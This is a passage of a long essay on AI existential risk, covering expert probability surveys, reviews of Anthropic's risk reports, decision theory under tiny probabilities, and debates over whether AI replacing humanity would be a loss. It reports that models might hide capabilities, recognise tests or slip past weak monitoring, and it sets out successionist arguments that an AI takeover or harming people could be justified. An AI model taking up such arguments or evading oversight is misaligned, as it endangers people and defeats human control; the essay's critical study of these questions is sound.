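In the 2023 survey of AI researchers mentioned earlier, 1,321 people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that four versions of the question got similar answers, with a median of 5% for three and 10% for the other.

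Newer estimates depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period this century. Their median estimate was 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by then, a scenario closer to the launch of a superintelligent AI.

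The table also shows three other sets of figures. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) reports forecasts made by AI systems in a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people who disagreed about the danger and worked together to find out why, though neither side moved much towards the other. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks.

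| Forecasters | Catastrophe | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar permanent disempowerment | No date | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 10% |
| AI systems, 2026 | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 | Under 5% |
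| Concerned experts in the collaboration | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics in the collaboration | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Saeri and colleagues' experts, 2025 | Dangerous capabilities cause over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2030 | 21.5% |

The earlier models use the chance that a launch would kill everyone, and none of these estimates measures quite that. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion survivors, and losing $100 billion would kill nobody. On the other hand, most of the estimates allow for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence. If all the danger comes from superintelligence, a researcher who answers 5% but sees only a 50% chance that anyone will build it must put the risk from a launch at 10%.

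Well-known individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9% and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, at 10–20%, while others give estimates close to zero. Many give no date, and some mean extinction while others mean a permanent loss of power. The estimates also depend on who is asked. An audience that chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of about 50%.

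### What the numbers rest on

Tetlock's remedy for vague predictions is to tie each one to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports Paul Christiano's warning of a "meaningful risk" of losing control very soon, but that warning is too vague to test this way. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, was more precise when he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10%. But Harford points out that waiting for the deadline is not a satisfactory way to test a forecast of extinction. Hinton says that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate.

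Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause a disaster that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. A forecaster who predicts such disasters well may deserve more trust about larger ones. But a decade without disasters, like a passed safety test, would be weak evidence of safety if dangerous systems behaved well until they could succeed in causing harm.

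Nielsen thinks that experts disagree mainly because they start from different assumptions, not because of self-interest. For example, they differ on whether institutions can keep up with AI. People have usually dealt with dangerous technologies as problems arose, and some forecasters on the 2026 panel expected early disasters to prompt protective measures before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Others thought that rapid progress would leave too little time. No existing data can show who is right, and Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as real-world frequencies.

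Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) tries to replace opinion with evidence from the systems themselves in assessing the danger that its models are misaligned. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. It also acknowledges that the models may be better at hiding capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

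Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the public version omits made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the company's internal report, so it is not a thorough audit. But if the models are safe mainly because they are weak, their safety is no reason to expect a superintelligence to be safe.

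A year earlier, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had called the corresponding risk "very low, but not fully negligible." In November 2026, METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again found that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) adds that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may only show that training taught the model to do well on such tests.

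### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

If researchers can't confidently rule out misalignment in today's models, they can't show that the risk from a superintelligence is below one in four million, the highest acceptable risk in the earlier example with 10^16 future lives. Someone who accepted that limit would have to reject a launch because of a danger too small for anyone to detect. Many people think reasoning is flawed if it lets such remote possibilities decide everything.

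In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, there is some prize so large that it would be better to take that chance of the prize than the sure benefit. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, illustrates this with a choice he calls Dyson's Wager. A donor can give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or to research on an exotic form of matter that has a tiny chance of leading to astronomically many blissful lives. If the possible number of lives is large enough, the research has the higher expected value.

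Rejecting fanaticism has implausible consequences, as Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2021). They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with a probability of 99.9%. This looks like an excellent trade, so the person accepts. Each further swap again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years of life, but the chance that it works is 0.999^50,000, or less than one in 10^21, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

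There are only three ways to respond. A reckless theory implies that every swap is worth making, and so that it is worth giving up a good year for almost no chance of getting anything. A timid theory implies that some swap should be refused, which means turning down a gain, however large, to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The third response is to say that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first. Someone who thinks this has no best ticket to choose, since there is always a reason to swap whichever one they hold.

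The economic models with bounded utility are timid in this sense. On the scale from Jones's model, where life today is worth 6 and the ceiling is 7, someone at 6.99 would refuse infinite wealth if it meant an extra 0.2% risk of death. That seems sensible when the gain is more consumer goods, such as televisions, but the same reasoning is much harder to accept when the gain is lives saved, because it implies that once enough people have been saved, saving billions more is worth almost nothing.

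Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He says its opponents must turn down attractive trades like the devil's, and must also either treat gambles with the same structure differently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Suppose someone would rather have a 50% chance of saving three million people than save one million for certain. If they think value has a ceiling, they must reverse that preference when both numbers are multiplied by a large enough factor. If they ignore every probability below one in a trillion, a chance slightly above that threshold could outweigh a large, certain benefit, while one slightly below it would count for nothing.

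His stranger objection is that, if extra happy lives matter less as their total number rises, a discovery about the population of ancient Egypt could change whether people today should accept a gamble, though nothing they do can affect the Egyptians. This is because the value of a future life would depend on how many happy lives there had already been. Worse, someone might know that every possible discovery would lead them to prefer the gamble, and still refuse it until they had made one of those discoveries. Wilkinson has since defended the Egyptian argument against the philosophers Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Zachary Goodsell in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

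These objections count mainly against ceilings on total value, not against every way of avoiding fanaticism, and someone who doesn't think the goodness of the world is a sum of lives can avoid the Egyptian one. They also don't make fanaticism a usable way to decide. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and promises to use magical powers to benefit an unimaginable number of people. You don't believe it, but if the promised number grows faster than the probability you give the promise shrinks, handing over the wallet eventually has the higher expected value. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* traces the puzzle to Yudkowsky and notes that he presented it as an unsolved problem, not as advice.

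### A reason to build as well as not to build

People usually complain about fanaticism when someone uses a small risk of extinction to argue for caution. The same reasoning can justify extraordinary recklessness. Greaves and MacAskill's estimates allow for 10^14 future people if humanity stays on Earth and 10^45 if digital minds fill the galaxy. Suppose that only superintelligence could make the larger future possible, and that a launch has a one-in-a-trillion chance of doing so and otherwise kills everyone. The expected number of future people is

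10^−12 × 10^45 = 10^33,

which is vastly more than the 10^14 people who would live if nobody built it. A fanatic who cared about the total would launch a machine that was almost certain to end humanity.

Suppose instead that people could fill the galaxy without superintelligence. A one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction would mean an expected loss of 10^33 lives, and the fanatic would refuse to launch superintelligence even if it brought every person on Earth a thousand years of happiness. The verdict depends entirely on which remote possibility the fanatic considers slightly more likely. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a probability of 10^−12 from one of 10^−15, so a calculation that depends on the difference can't guide the decision.

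None of this applies to a 5% or 10% risk. A person who ignores every probability below one in a million still has to count such a risk in full. The stakes also don't need to be astronomical for a 10% risk to be too high. In the example where a launch gives the living 60 years instead of 40, suppose that a successful launch does nothing for later generations, and that their lives together count for only four times as much as the 320 billion life years the living have left. The highest acceptable risk is then about 9%. If a successful launch gives the living 1,400 years, a 10% risk becomes unacceptable once the future counts for about 300 times as much as those 320 billion life years. That is about 1.4 trillion lives of 70 years, a little over 1% of the estimate for a humanity that never leaves Earth.

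The charge of fanaticism, though, is stronger or weaker depending on who is deciding. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a donor's $100 has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, so the charge has some force against their comparison of such donations with buying mosquito nets. It has much less force against a decision about whether to launch, because a government that could stop a launch would remove all of its risk by doing so.

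Small individual contributions are often less speculative than critics suggest. The journalist Dylan Matthews complained that nobody could tell whether safety work had a 10^−15 or a 10^−50 chance of success. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* replies that uncertainty about whether something will work is no reason to think its chances are minute. It compares safety work to volunteering for an American presidential campaign, which has between a one-in-100,000 and a one-in-ten-million chance of swinging the result, yet nobody says the volunteers have been fooled by a philosophical puzzle. The comparison works if safety research has similar odds, and showing that requires evidence about the research itself, not about the size of the future.

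### Refusing a gamble with better odds

A person can reject building superintelligence as too risky without appealing to astronomical stakes or tiny probabilities. Suppose building it has a 90% chance of an outcome worth 100 and a 10% chance of one worth 0, while not building it guarantees an outcome worth 85. The expected value of building is 90, so a strict maximiser of expected value would build, but a more cautious person might prefer the guaranteed 85.

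The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that allows for this kind of caution in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Risk-weighted expected utility starts with the value of the worst outcome and then adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on its probability:

worst + r(p) × (best − worst).

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², the chance of doing better than the worst case counts for less. Building is then worth 0.9² × 100 = 81, so not building is better. The highest acceptable risk falls from 15% to about 8%.

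This caution comes entirely from how the person treats probabilities, whereas γ in Bostrom's and Jones's models reflects how they value outcomes. For an individual's life expectancy, squaring the probability of success lowers the now-or-never limit from 97% to 83% if success brings 1,400 years, and from 33% to 18% if it brings 60. This caution therefore matters most when the promised gain is modest.

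Uncertainty about the probability can matter as much as attitudes to risk. The 2023 survey's median of 5% is well below both limits in the 90-to-85 example, so it favours building under either rule. Its mean of 16.2% is above both limits. Someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, and would then refuse to build even with no special aversion to risk.

An awkward consequence of Buchak's theory is that a person can make a plan and then reject it when the time comes to act. Suppose someone flips a coin before the choice. On heads, the world gets the outcome worth 100 whatever anyone decided. On tails, it faces the original choice. A person who squares probabilities and has to commit before the flip will plan to build, since that plan is worth 0.95² × 100 = 90.25, while the plan not to build is worth 85 + 0.5² × 15 = 88.75. But if the coin lands tails,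 the same person will refuse to build, even though the options are the same and only the chance of heads is gone. Defenders reply that it is reasonable to care about the overall spread of outcomes, which did change. This is still a practical problem for a society that makes plans years before a launch, if it can predict that it will abandon them.

### Would a cautious utilitarian prefer extinction?

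Richard Pettigrew argues in *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?* (2024) that risk aversion, which seems to favour protecting humanity, can lead a total utilitarian to favour hastening extinction instead. On the total utilitarian view, a long future full of misery would be far worse than extinction. A risk-averse person gives extra weight to the worst possibility, and the longer the future could be, the worse that possibility is.

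As an illustration, suppose that humanity's survival has a 70% chance of leading to a happy future worth 100 and a 30% chance of leading to a miserable one worth −100, and that extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 40. If the probability is squared, survival is worth

−100 + 0.7² × 200 = −2,

and extinction comes out ahead. Multiplying both futures by a trillion makes no difference, since the sign of the result stays the same. Pettigrew adds that people who aren't cautious themselves can't simply ignore this, because someone choosing on behalf of others should take account of the others' attitudes to risk, and most people are risk-averse.

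The argument works only if the chance of misery is high or the decision-maker is extremely cautious. If probabilities are squared, survival is worth having when the chance of a miserable future is below about 29%. If that chance is only 5%, the good future's probability would have to be raised to the 14th power before extinction looked better. Someone that cautious would value a 90% chance of gaining 100 at only 23, and would hardly ever take a risk in ordinary life.

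Extinction is also final, whereas people who survive can learn more and change course. This gives a cautious person a reason to keep humanity going for now, unless the miserable future would be impossible to escape once it began. Deliberately ending humanity would also mean killing eight billion people, nearly all of whom want to live. It would be very odd to defer to their dislike of risk while ignoring that wish. Most people will take the conclusion as a sign that one of the premises is false. The most doubtful premise is that a future's goodness is just its happiness minus its suffering, with no other limit on what anyone may do to improve the total.

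Pettigrew's argument still matters to the choice about superintelligence because it shows that "be cautious" is incomplete advice. A cautious total utilitarian would worry less about a launch that killed everyone than about one that created a permanent tyranny or vast numbers of suffering minds. They might accept a design with a higher risk of extinction if it made tyranny or mass suffering less likely. Someone who cares mainly about the people now alive could share the worry about tyranny but would never regard those people's deaths as a safe alternative.

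### When nobody knows the probabilities

Every rule so far has used a definite probability. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that people don't even have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes if AI systems begin designing better successors. If so, a figure such as 10% may give a false impression of knowledge, and a decision-maker may want a rule that doesn't need a probability.

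The precautionary principle is the best-known candidate. Under the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Applied to AI, this supports spending on safety before anyone has proved the danger, but it doesn't settle whether to build superintelligence. A stronger version forbids a technology that may be dangerous until its builders have shown that it is safe. The 2025 statement's demand for broad scientific consensus is close to this. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that when every option carries some danger, the stronger version forbids them all, since nobody can prove that doing without a technology is safe either.

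Maximin is a more precise rule, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the 90-to-85 example, the worst result of building is 0 and the worst result of not building is 85, so maximin rules out building, and would do so even if the chance of success were 99.9999%. The rule would be absurd if used everywhere, because it would forbid crossing a road to collect a fortune if crossing carried any risk of death.

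John Rawls, who used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought it made sense only under three conditions. People must have little idea of the probabilities, they must care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the other options must have outcomes they could hardly accept. Stephen Gardiner later proposed these conditions as a core version of the precautionary principle. A launch plausibly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, and perhaps the one about probabilities. Whether it meets the condition about gains depends on people's age and health.

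The more damaging reply is that not building doesn't guarantee 85, since humanity could also die out without superintelligence. Suppose not building carries a 5% chance of an outcome worth 0.

| Rule | Build | Do not build, guaranteed 85 | Do not build, 5% chance of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 90 | 85 | 80.75 |
| Probability squared | 81 | 85 | 76.7 |
| Maximin | 0 | 85 | 0 |

Maximin now ranks the two options equally, no matter how much more likely one catastrophe is than the other. The cautious rule now favours building instead, and would for any danger above about 2.4%. So a risk-averse person who assumes the alternative to a launch is perfectly safe will get the wrong answer if that alternative isn't safe.

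A less extreme rule still uses probabilities but allows for uncertainty about them. The decision-maker chooses a range of plausible probabilities for each option, calculates the option's expected value at the least favourable end of that range, and picks the option with the highest result. If the risk from building is somewhere between 1% and 20%, building is worth at least 80. That is less than the guaranteed 85 from not building, so under this rule the decision-maker should not build. But if the chance of disaster without building could be as high as 10%, not building is worth only 76.5 at worst, and the decision-maker should build.

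Under this rule, the result depends mostly on the choice of range. If the range has to include every expert's opinion, Yampolskiy's 99.9% makes building worth a tenth of a point, and the rule becomes almost as strict as maximin. If it includes only the Forecasting Research Institute's medians, which stop at 10%, building is acceptable even against a guaranteed 85. There is no neutral way to decide which opinions are reasonable enough to count, but evidence can change the range. Better tests of alignment could narrow it for building, and better defences against pandemics and war could narrow it for the alternative.

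## Would it be a loss if AI replaced humanity?

Most of the calculations so far give extinction a value of zero. That makes sense for an asteroid strike, which would leave nobody behind. But an AI that killed everyone would still exist afterwards, and it might build its own civilisation. If AI systems can have welfare, meaning that their lives can go well or badly for them, that civilisation could contain as much welfare as a human one, or more. Total utilitarianism counts everyone's welfare equally, so a total utilitarian can't assume that an AI takeover would be a loss.

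### Barnett's argument

The researcher Matthew Barnett has used this point against the usual longtermist case for delay, in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) and later writing. That case combines Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" argument, that a small cut in existential risk is worth a long delay, with the claim that delay would give researchers time to make AI safer. Barnett objects that the two don't fit together, because Bostrom's argument concerns catastrophes that destroy nearly all future value. An asteroid could do that, but a misaligned AI might settle the galaxy itself, and a future without humans could then be just as valuable.

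A utilitarian who treats a takeover as seriously as the asteroid must also assume that an AI civilisation would be worth far less than a human one. Barnett says that longtermists rarely argue for this. He suspects that many of them care about the survival of the human species for its own sake, which isn't a utilitarian concern. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he calls the preference for human values over AI values "largely arbitrary and baseless" from an impartial point of view. He also compares a takeover to the way every generation dies and is replaced by people with somewhat different values.

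Barnett agrees that it would be terrible for an AI to kill eight billion people. But he argues that anyone who objects only on those people's behalf has adopted a person-affecting view, and so must also count the deaths that delaying AI would cause.

| What matters | Aligning AI | Delaying AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare, whoever has it | Unclear, perhaps neutral | Unclear, perhaps neutral |
| Survival of the human species | Clearly good | Clearly good if the risk is not negligible |
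| People alive now or soon | Clearly good | Probably bad if the risk is below one in three |

Someone who holds the view in the middle row might delay a cure for ageing by a century to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, even though billions of people would die as a result. Barnett finds this view unconvincing and calls it speciesist because it favours humans simply for being human. The one-in-three figure in the bottom row draws on Jones's models, where a limit that high requires either log utility or much longer lives.

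A little algebra shows how much the top row depends on the comparison between the two civilisations. Let *k* be the value of an AI civilisation as a fraction of the value of a human-led one. If a delay raises the chance of a human-led future by Δp, and a good future would last *L* years, the delay is worthwhile up to at least

Δp × (1 − k) × L.

Bostrom's original argument corresponds to *k* = 0, where one percentage point of safety is worth at least ten million years of delay if *L* is a billion. The figure falls to five million years if an AI civilisation would be half as good as ours, and to 100,000 years if it would be 99% as good. So the utilitarian case for delay holds even if an AI civilisation would be almost as good as ours, and fails only if *k* is expected to be 1 or more.

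Barnett thinks nobody knows enough to rule that out. If *k* is equally likely to be 0 or 2, its average is 1 and a total utilitarian gains nothing from delay. If the chance of 0 is 60% instead of 50%, the average is 0.8 and a delay of two million years is worthwhile. No available evidence could distinguish between those two probabilities, so Barnett has good reason to call the value of delay unclear, but he would need much more evidence to show that it is zero.

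### Would the AIs feel anything?

The most common reply to Barnett is that AIs may have no experiences at all. If so, a galaxy full of them would be worth no more than an empty one, at least to a utilitarian who values only experience.

Experts support this reply less than one might expect. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise about digital minds, which they define as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent thought it 90% likely that such minds are possible in principle and 50% likely that somebody would create one by 2050. But many respondents already worked on digital minds, and people who choose to study them probably find them more plausible than others do.

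Research on whether existing AI systems are conscious is inconclusive. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) found that the evidence against consciousness in language models was "not decisive", and much weaker than the evidence against it in ELIZA, a simple early chatbot. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) applied another model to today's systems and estimated the probability of consciousness at about 40% on an optimistic reading of the evidence, but 0.5% on a different reading. The underlying problem, according to *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026), is that there are hundreds of theories of consciousness and no agreement on which, if any, is right.

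Barnett expects sophisticated AIs to be conscious. He argues that consciousness probably evolved separately in octopuses and in the ancestors of humans, so it can't be very rare. He also argues that most theories tie consciousness to how a system processes information, whatever the system is made of. The octopus is weaker evidence than he suggests, because octopuses and humans are both animals with neurons, unlike computers. He adds that some utilitarians count satisfied preferences as welfare even if nobody feels anything.

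A human-led future would probably also rely on AI labour, and Barnett expects its builders to choose conscious or unconscious workers according to cost, just as a misaligned AI would. If so, doubts about machine consciousness apply to both futures. Greaves and MacAskill's highest estimate of the future population depends on digital minds, so longtermists who use it to show how much is at stake can't also dismiss AI civilisation on the grounds that computers can't feel.

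### Who would aim at welfare?

A conscious civilisation could still contain little happiness if nobody in it cared about happiness. People who feel warmly towards AI successors often think of them as humanity's children. Paul Christiano has replied that companies are an equally good comparison, and that one might as well imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading across the universe and maximising profit. Barnett isn't sure this would be so bad. He sees no great moral difference between a person who wants a luxury watch and an AI that wants to make a paperclip, provided each gets some satisfaction from succeeding.

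His critics think nearly all the value would instead come from whoever set out to create it. Any happiness that arose as a by-product of work or consumption would be tiny compared with what a civilisation could create on purpose, by running computers designed to hold the best possible lives. Those who wanted to do this might not need to be a majority. If a tenth of humanity wanted to fill distant galaxies with happy minds while the rest wanted status and the best land on Earth, the tenth could buy most of the computing power cheaply.

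Barnett answers that welfare isn't humanity's main aim either. Few people are total utilitarians. People are having fewer children, and they breed vast numbers of animals mainly to eat them. Most would rather protect a wilderness than cover it with data centres full of happy minds. AIs learn from human writing, so they might pick up utilitarian ideas as easily as people do, and they might have fewer competing commitments. If so, a misaligned AI could do more for total welfare than humans would if they kept control.

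One critic replied with a simple model. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, that a human-led civilisation gives equal weight to 1,000 of them, and that yours is one of the 1,000. An AI with values drawn at random from the million would, on average, give yours only a thousandth of the weight that humanity would. This exaggerates the gap, since an AI that learns from human writing wouldn't have random values. If there were an even chance that its values came from humanity's thousand, human control would be only about twice as good for yours. That would make *k* 0.5, which still justifies millions of years of delay. The critics therefore only have to show that people are somewhat more likely than AIs to pursue what a utilitarian cares about. That seems plausible, because some people already pursue it, and an AI that had just killed everyone would have shown little concern for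 any welfare but its own.

Human control also leaves people free to hand the universe over to AIs if they later conclude that AIs would make better use of it, whereas nobody could reverse an AI takeover. Barnett objects that this option is valuable only if humanity would choose well, and he doubts that it would. Even so, a total utilitarian loses very little by waiting and should prefer a small chance of a wise choice to none.

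### Minds that could be far happier than ours

So far, *k* has reflected the number of happy AIs, but it could also rise if each AI were much happier than a person can be. Philosophers call a being with a vastly greater capacity for welfare than a human a super-beneficiary. A digital mind might have more intense experiences than any brain can produce, fit many more experiences into each hour by running on faster hardware, or keep adding processors. If each had 1,000 times the capacity of a typical human, eight million such minds would have as much capacity for welfare as all of humanity.

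Caviola and Saad asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system built by 2040, and to estimate what share of all digital-mind welfare would come from super-beneficiaries ten years later. The most common answer was zero and the median was 7.5%, but a minority expected a large share, which raised the mean to 23.1%. These forecasts cover a single decade, so they are little evidence about whether super-beneficiaries are possible in the long run. Some respondents doubted that companies would have a commercial reason to build them, or that welfare grows in proportion to computing power, and some thought that comparing the welfare of such different minds made no sense.

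Derek Parfit argued that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99% of humanity, because it would also prevent every future life. In *When Mass Suicide Might be Morally Right* (2014), the philosopher Émile Torres reasons that if preventing future happiness is so bad, then failing to create a superintelligence that could be happier than all of humanity put together is also very bad. An unwelcome consequence of this reasoning is that the duty to avoid extinction becomes a duty to build such a superintelligence.

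If a superintelligence enjoyed torturing people to death, and its pleasure outweighed their misery plus the happiness they would otherwise have had, a utilitarian should let it continue, because unplugging it would lower total happiness. By the same reasoning, an AI would be right to take people apart to make paperclips if it enjoyed the work enough. Torres compares such an AI to builders who don't ask worms and beetles for permission before starting on a house.

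The essay draws these conclusions only for those who accept its premises, and it doesn't claim to refute utilitarianism. The conclusions are still a serious objection to utilitarianism, because most people are far more certain that it would be wrong to let a machine torture everyone to death than that the best outcome is always the one with the most happiness. A utilitarian can reply that humanity and a happy superintelligence would seldom conflict, since the superintelligence could leave the Sun to humanity and use the other ten trillion or so stars in the Virgo Supercluster. But a strict maximiser would take the Sun as well if that added anything to total happiness.

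Some people think humanity should build its own successor. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* describes a symposium in San Francisco hosted by Daniel Faggella, who thinks the only moral aim of artificial general intelligence should be a "Worthy Successor" with more moral value than all of humanity. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says such ideas have gradually gained momentum, and notes that some of their supporters explicitly oppose tormenting or destroying people. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls for a new humanism in response. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that the idea of a worthy successor appeals to people building a technology they believe could end humanity because they need a story in which they are the heroes. This may be why some people hold the view, but it has no bearing on whether they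 are right.

In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) rejects the idea that everyone's welfare should count equally. He thinks utilitarian logic implies that we should "repeal and replace ourselves" if digital minds are cheaper to run and easier to keep happy, and he asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer that feels bliss thousands of times more intense than any human's. In his view, an agent should weight each individual's welfare from 0 to 1, according to how much of the agent's own pattern of memories, relationships and projects that individual carries, and then add up the results. This would amount to utilitarianism if everyone's weight were 1, and to egoism if the agent's were 1 and everyone else's were 0.

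Information counts for less in each mind when many minds share it, so a hundred trillion near-identical AIs would add little to the total. But the same rule gives very little weight to a lonely stranger, and almost none to a newly created mind that is suffering and has no ties to anyone. Hendrycks says that a low weight isn't zero, so a great enough harm to a stranger can still outweigh a small sacrifice. That may be enough for ordinary charity, but it would poorly protect digital minds if people ever create them in large numbers and treat them badly.

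### What "human extinction" means

Torres later addressed the ethics of extinction by superintelligence directly in a 2025 paper. The paper distinguishes going extinct, a process that may involve pain and early death, from being extinct, the state that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that a violent process would be terrible, but people disagree about whether the absence of humanity would also be bad.

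Suppose a superintelligence used honest arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and the last person died peacefully 120 years later. An equivalence view, as Torres calls it, holds that extinction is exactly as bad as the process that leads to it, so nothing bad would have happened. A further-loss view holds that it would still be a tragedy, because there would be no more happy lives, art or science, and humanity's unfinished projects would never be completed. Pro-extinctionists would welcome the result because it would end human suffering and the damage people do to nature, though most condemn achieving it through violence.

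Torres holds a qualified equivalence view. On this view, there is no duty to create happier beings, because nobody suffers by never existing, but a takeover that kills eight billion people is still wrong. Like the person-affecting view, it gives no reason to regret humanity dying out peacefully. Many people would still regret that, even if AIs continued the science. A further-loss view can explain why, if it counts the loss of human friendships, families and jokes, which no successor could have on our behalf.

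The paper also shows that people who agree on preventing human extinction may mean different things by it. Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originates on Earth. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants with comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Under either definition, a superintelligence that qualified as a successor could kill every person on Earth without causing human extinction. In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres links longtermism to a form of pro-extinctionism that is influential in Silicon Valley. That is unfair to the many longtermists who want to delay AI so that it doesn't kill anyone, but they need to say whether they are protecting people or their successors.

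### Futures full of suffering

All of this assumes that the successors would be happy. Caviola and Saad asked respondents to predict the overall welfare of digital minds ten years after the first one is created. The average answer was only slightly positive, and a fifth of respondents expected overall welfare to be negative. Reasons for pessimism included painful training, monotonous work and owners who don't realise that their systems can suffer.

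Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that suffering risks, or s-risks, deserve as much attention as extinction. They define an s-risk as the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. Suffering could reach that scale even in a civilisation where only a tiny fraction of people suffered. If one in a billion of Greaves and MacAskill's 10^45 future people lived in torment, there would be 10^36 victims.

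A superintelligence could cause suffering on a vast scale without malice. Pain is useful for guiding behaviour, so an AI that didn't care about suffering might build pain into huge numbers of worker systems. It might also run simulations of people detailed enough to be conscious, experiment on them and delete them. An AI that did care about welfare could be dangerous too. If it took Bostrom's estimates of the potential lives lost to delay literally, it might use suffering robots to settle space sooner, because the happy lives gained would outnumber the miserable ones. Sotala and Gloor also describe an AI that cares only about humans. It might treat people very well, and many would call it aligned, but it might be indifferent to everything else.

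This gives people who prioritize preventing suffering a stronger reason than most to oppose superintelligence. Some of them believe that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. Others see little value in creating happy people, or think happiness is valuable only as relief from suffering. They give little or no weight to the happy lives that builders promise, but full weight to any miserable ones.

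As an illustration, suppose that a launch has an 85% chance of a happy future, a 10% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of a future with as much misery as the good one has happiness. If suffering counts *w* times as much as happiness and extinction counts as zero, the launch is worth

0.85 − 0.05w,

which is positive for any *w* below 17. MacAskill's personal weights of four to ten would therefore still favour this launch over an empty future. Someone who thinks that nothing can outweigh torture would reject it at any odds, if the alternative were free of that danger.

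Sotala and Gloor argue that a technologically advanced civilisation could also produce enormous suffering without a superintelligence in charge. Competition might favour anxious minds that never stop working, if they were more productive than happy ones. People might fill their games with conscious characters who exist only for players to hurt. An aligned superintelligence with enough power could prevent all of this, and few other authorities could. If the chance of such a future were 8% without a superintelligence and 5% if one were launched, someone who cared only about preventing suffering should want the launch. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off minds anywhere in the universe has another reason to want an aligned superintelligence, because it might relieve suffering that people didn't cause and can't reach, starting with that of wild animals.

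Nobody knows which of these two probabilities is higher. Sotala and Gloor support their scenarios with historical cases such as the slave trade and factory farming, in which new technology made cruelty possible on a larger scale. They also report the counterargument that people are "not evil, just lazy", and will stop farming animals in cruel conditions once it is cheaper to grow meat from cells. Carl Shulman has argued that even a weak preference for kindness could make happiness outweigh suffering, if civilisations that deliberately created intense pleasure outnumbered those that created intense pain. That makes a future with more misery than happiness less likely, but a mostly happy future could still contain an astronomical amount of suffering.

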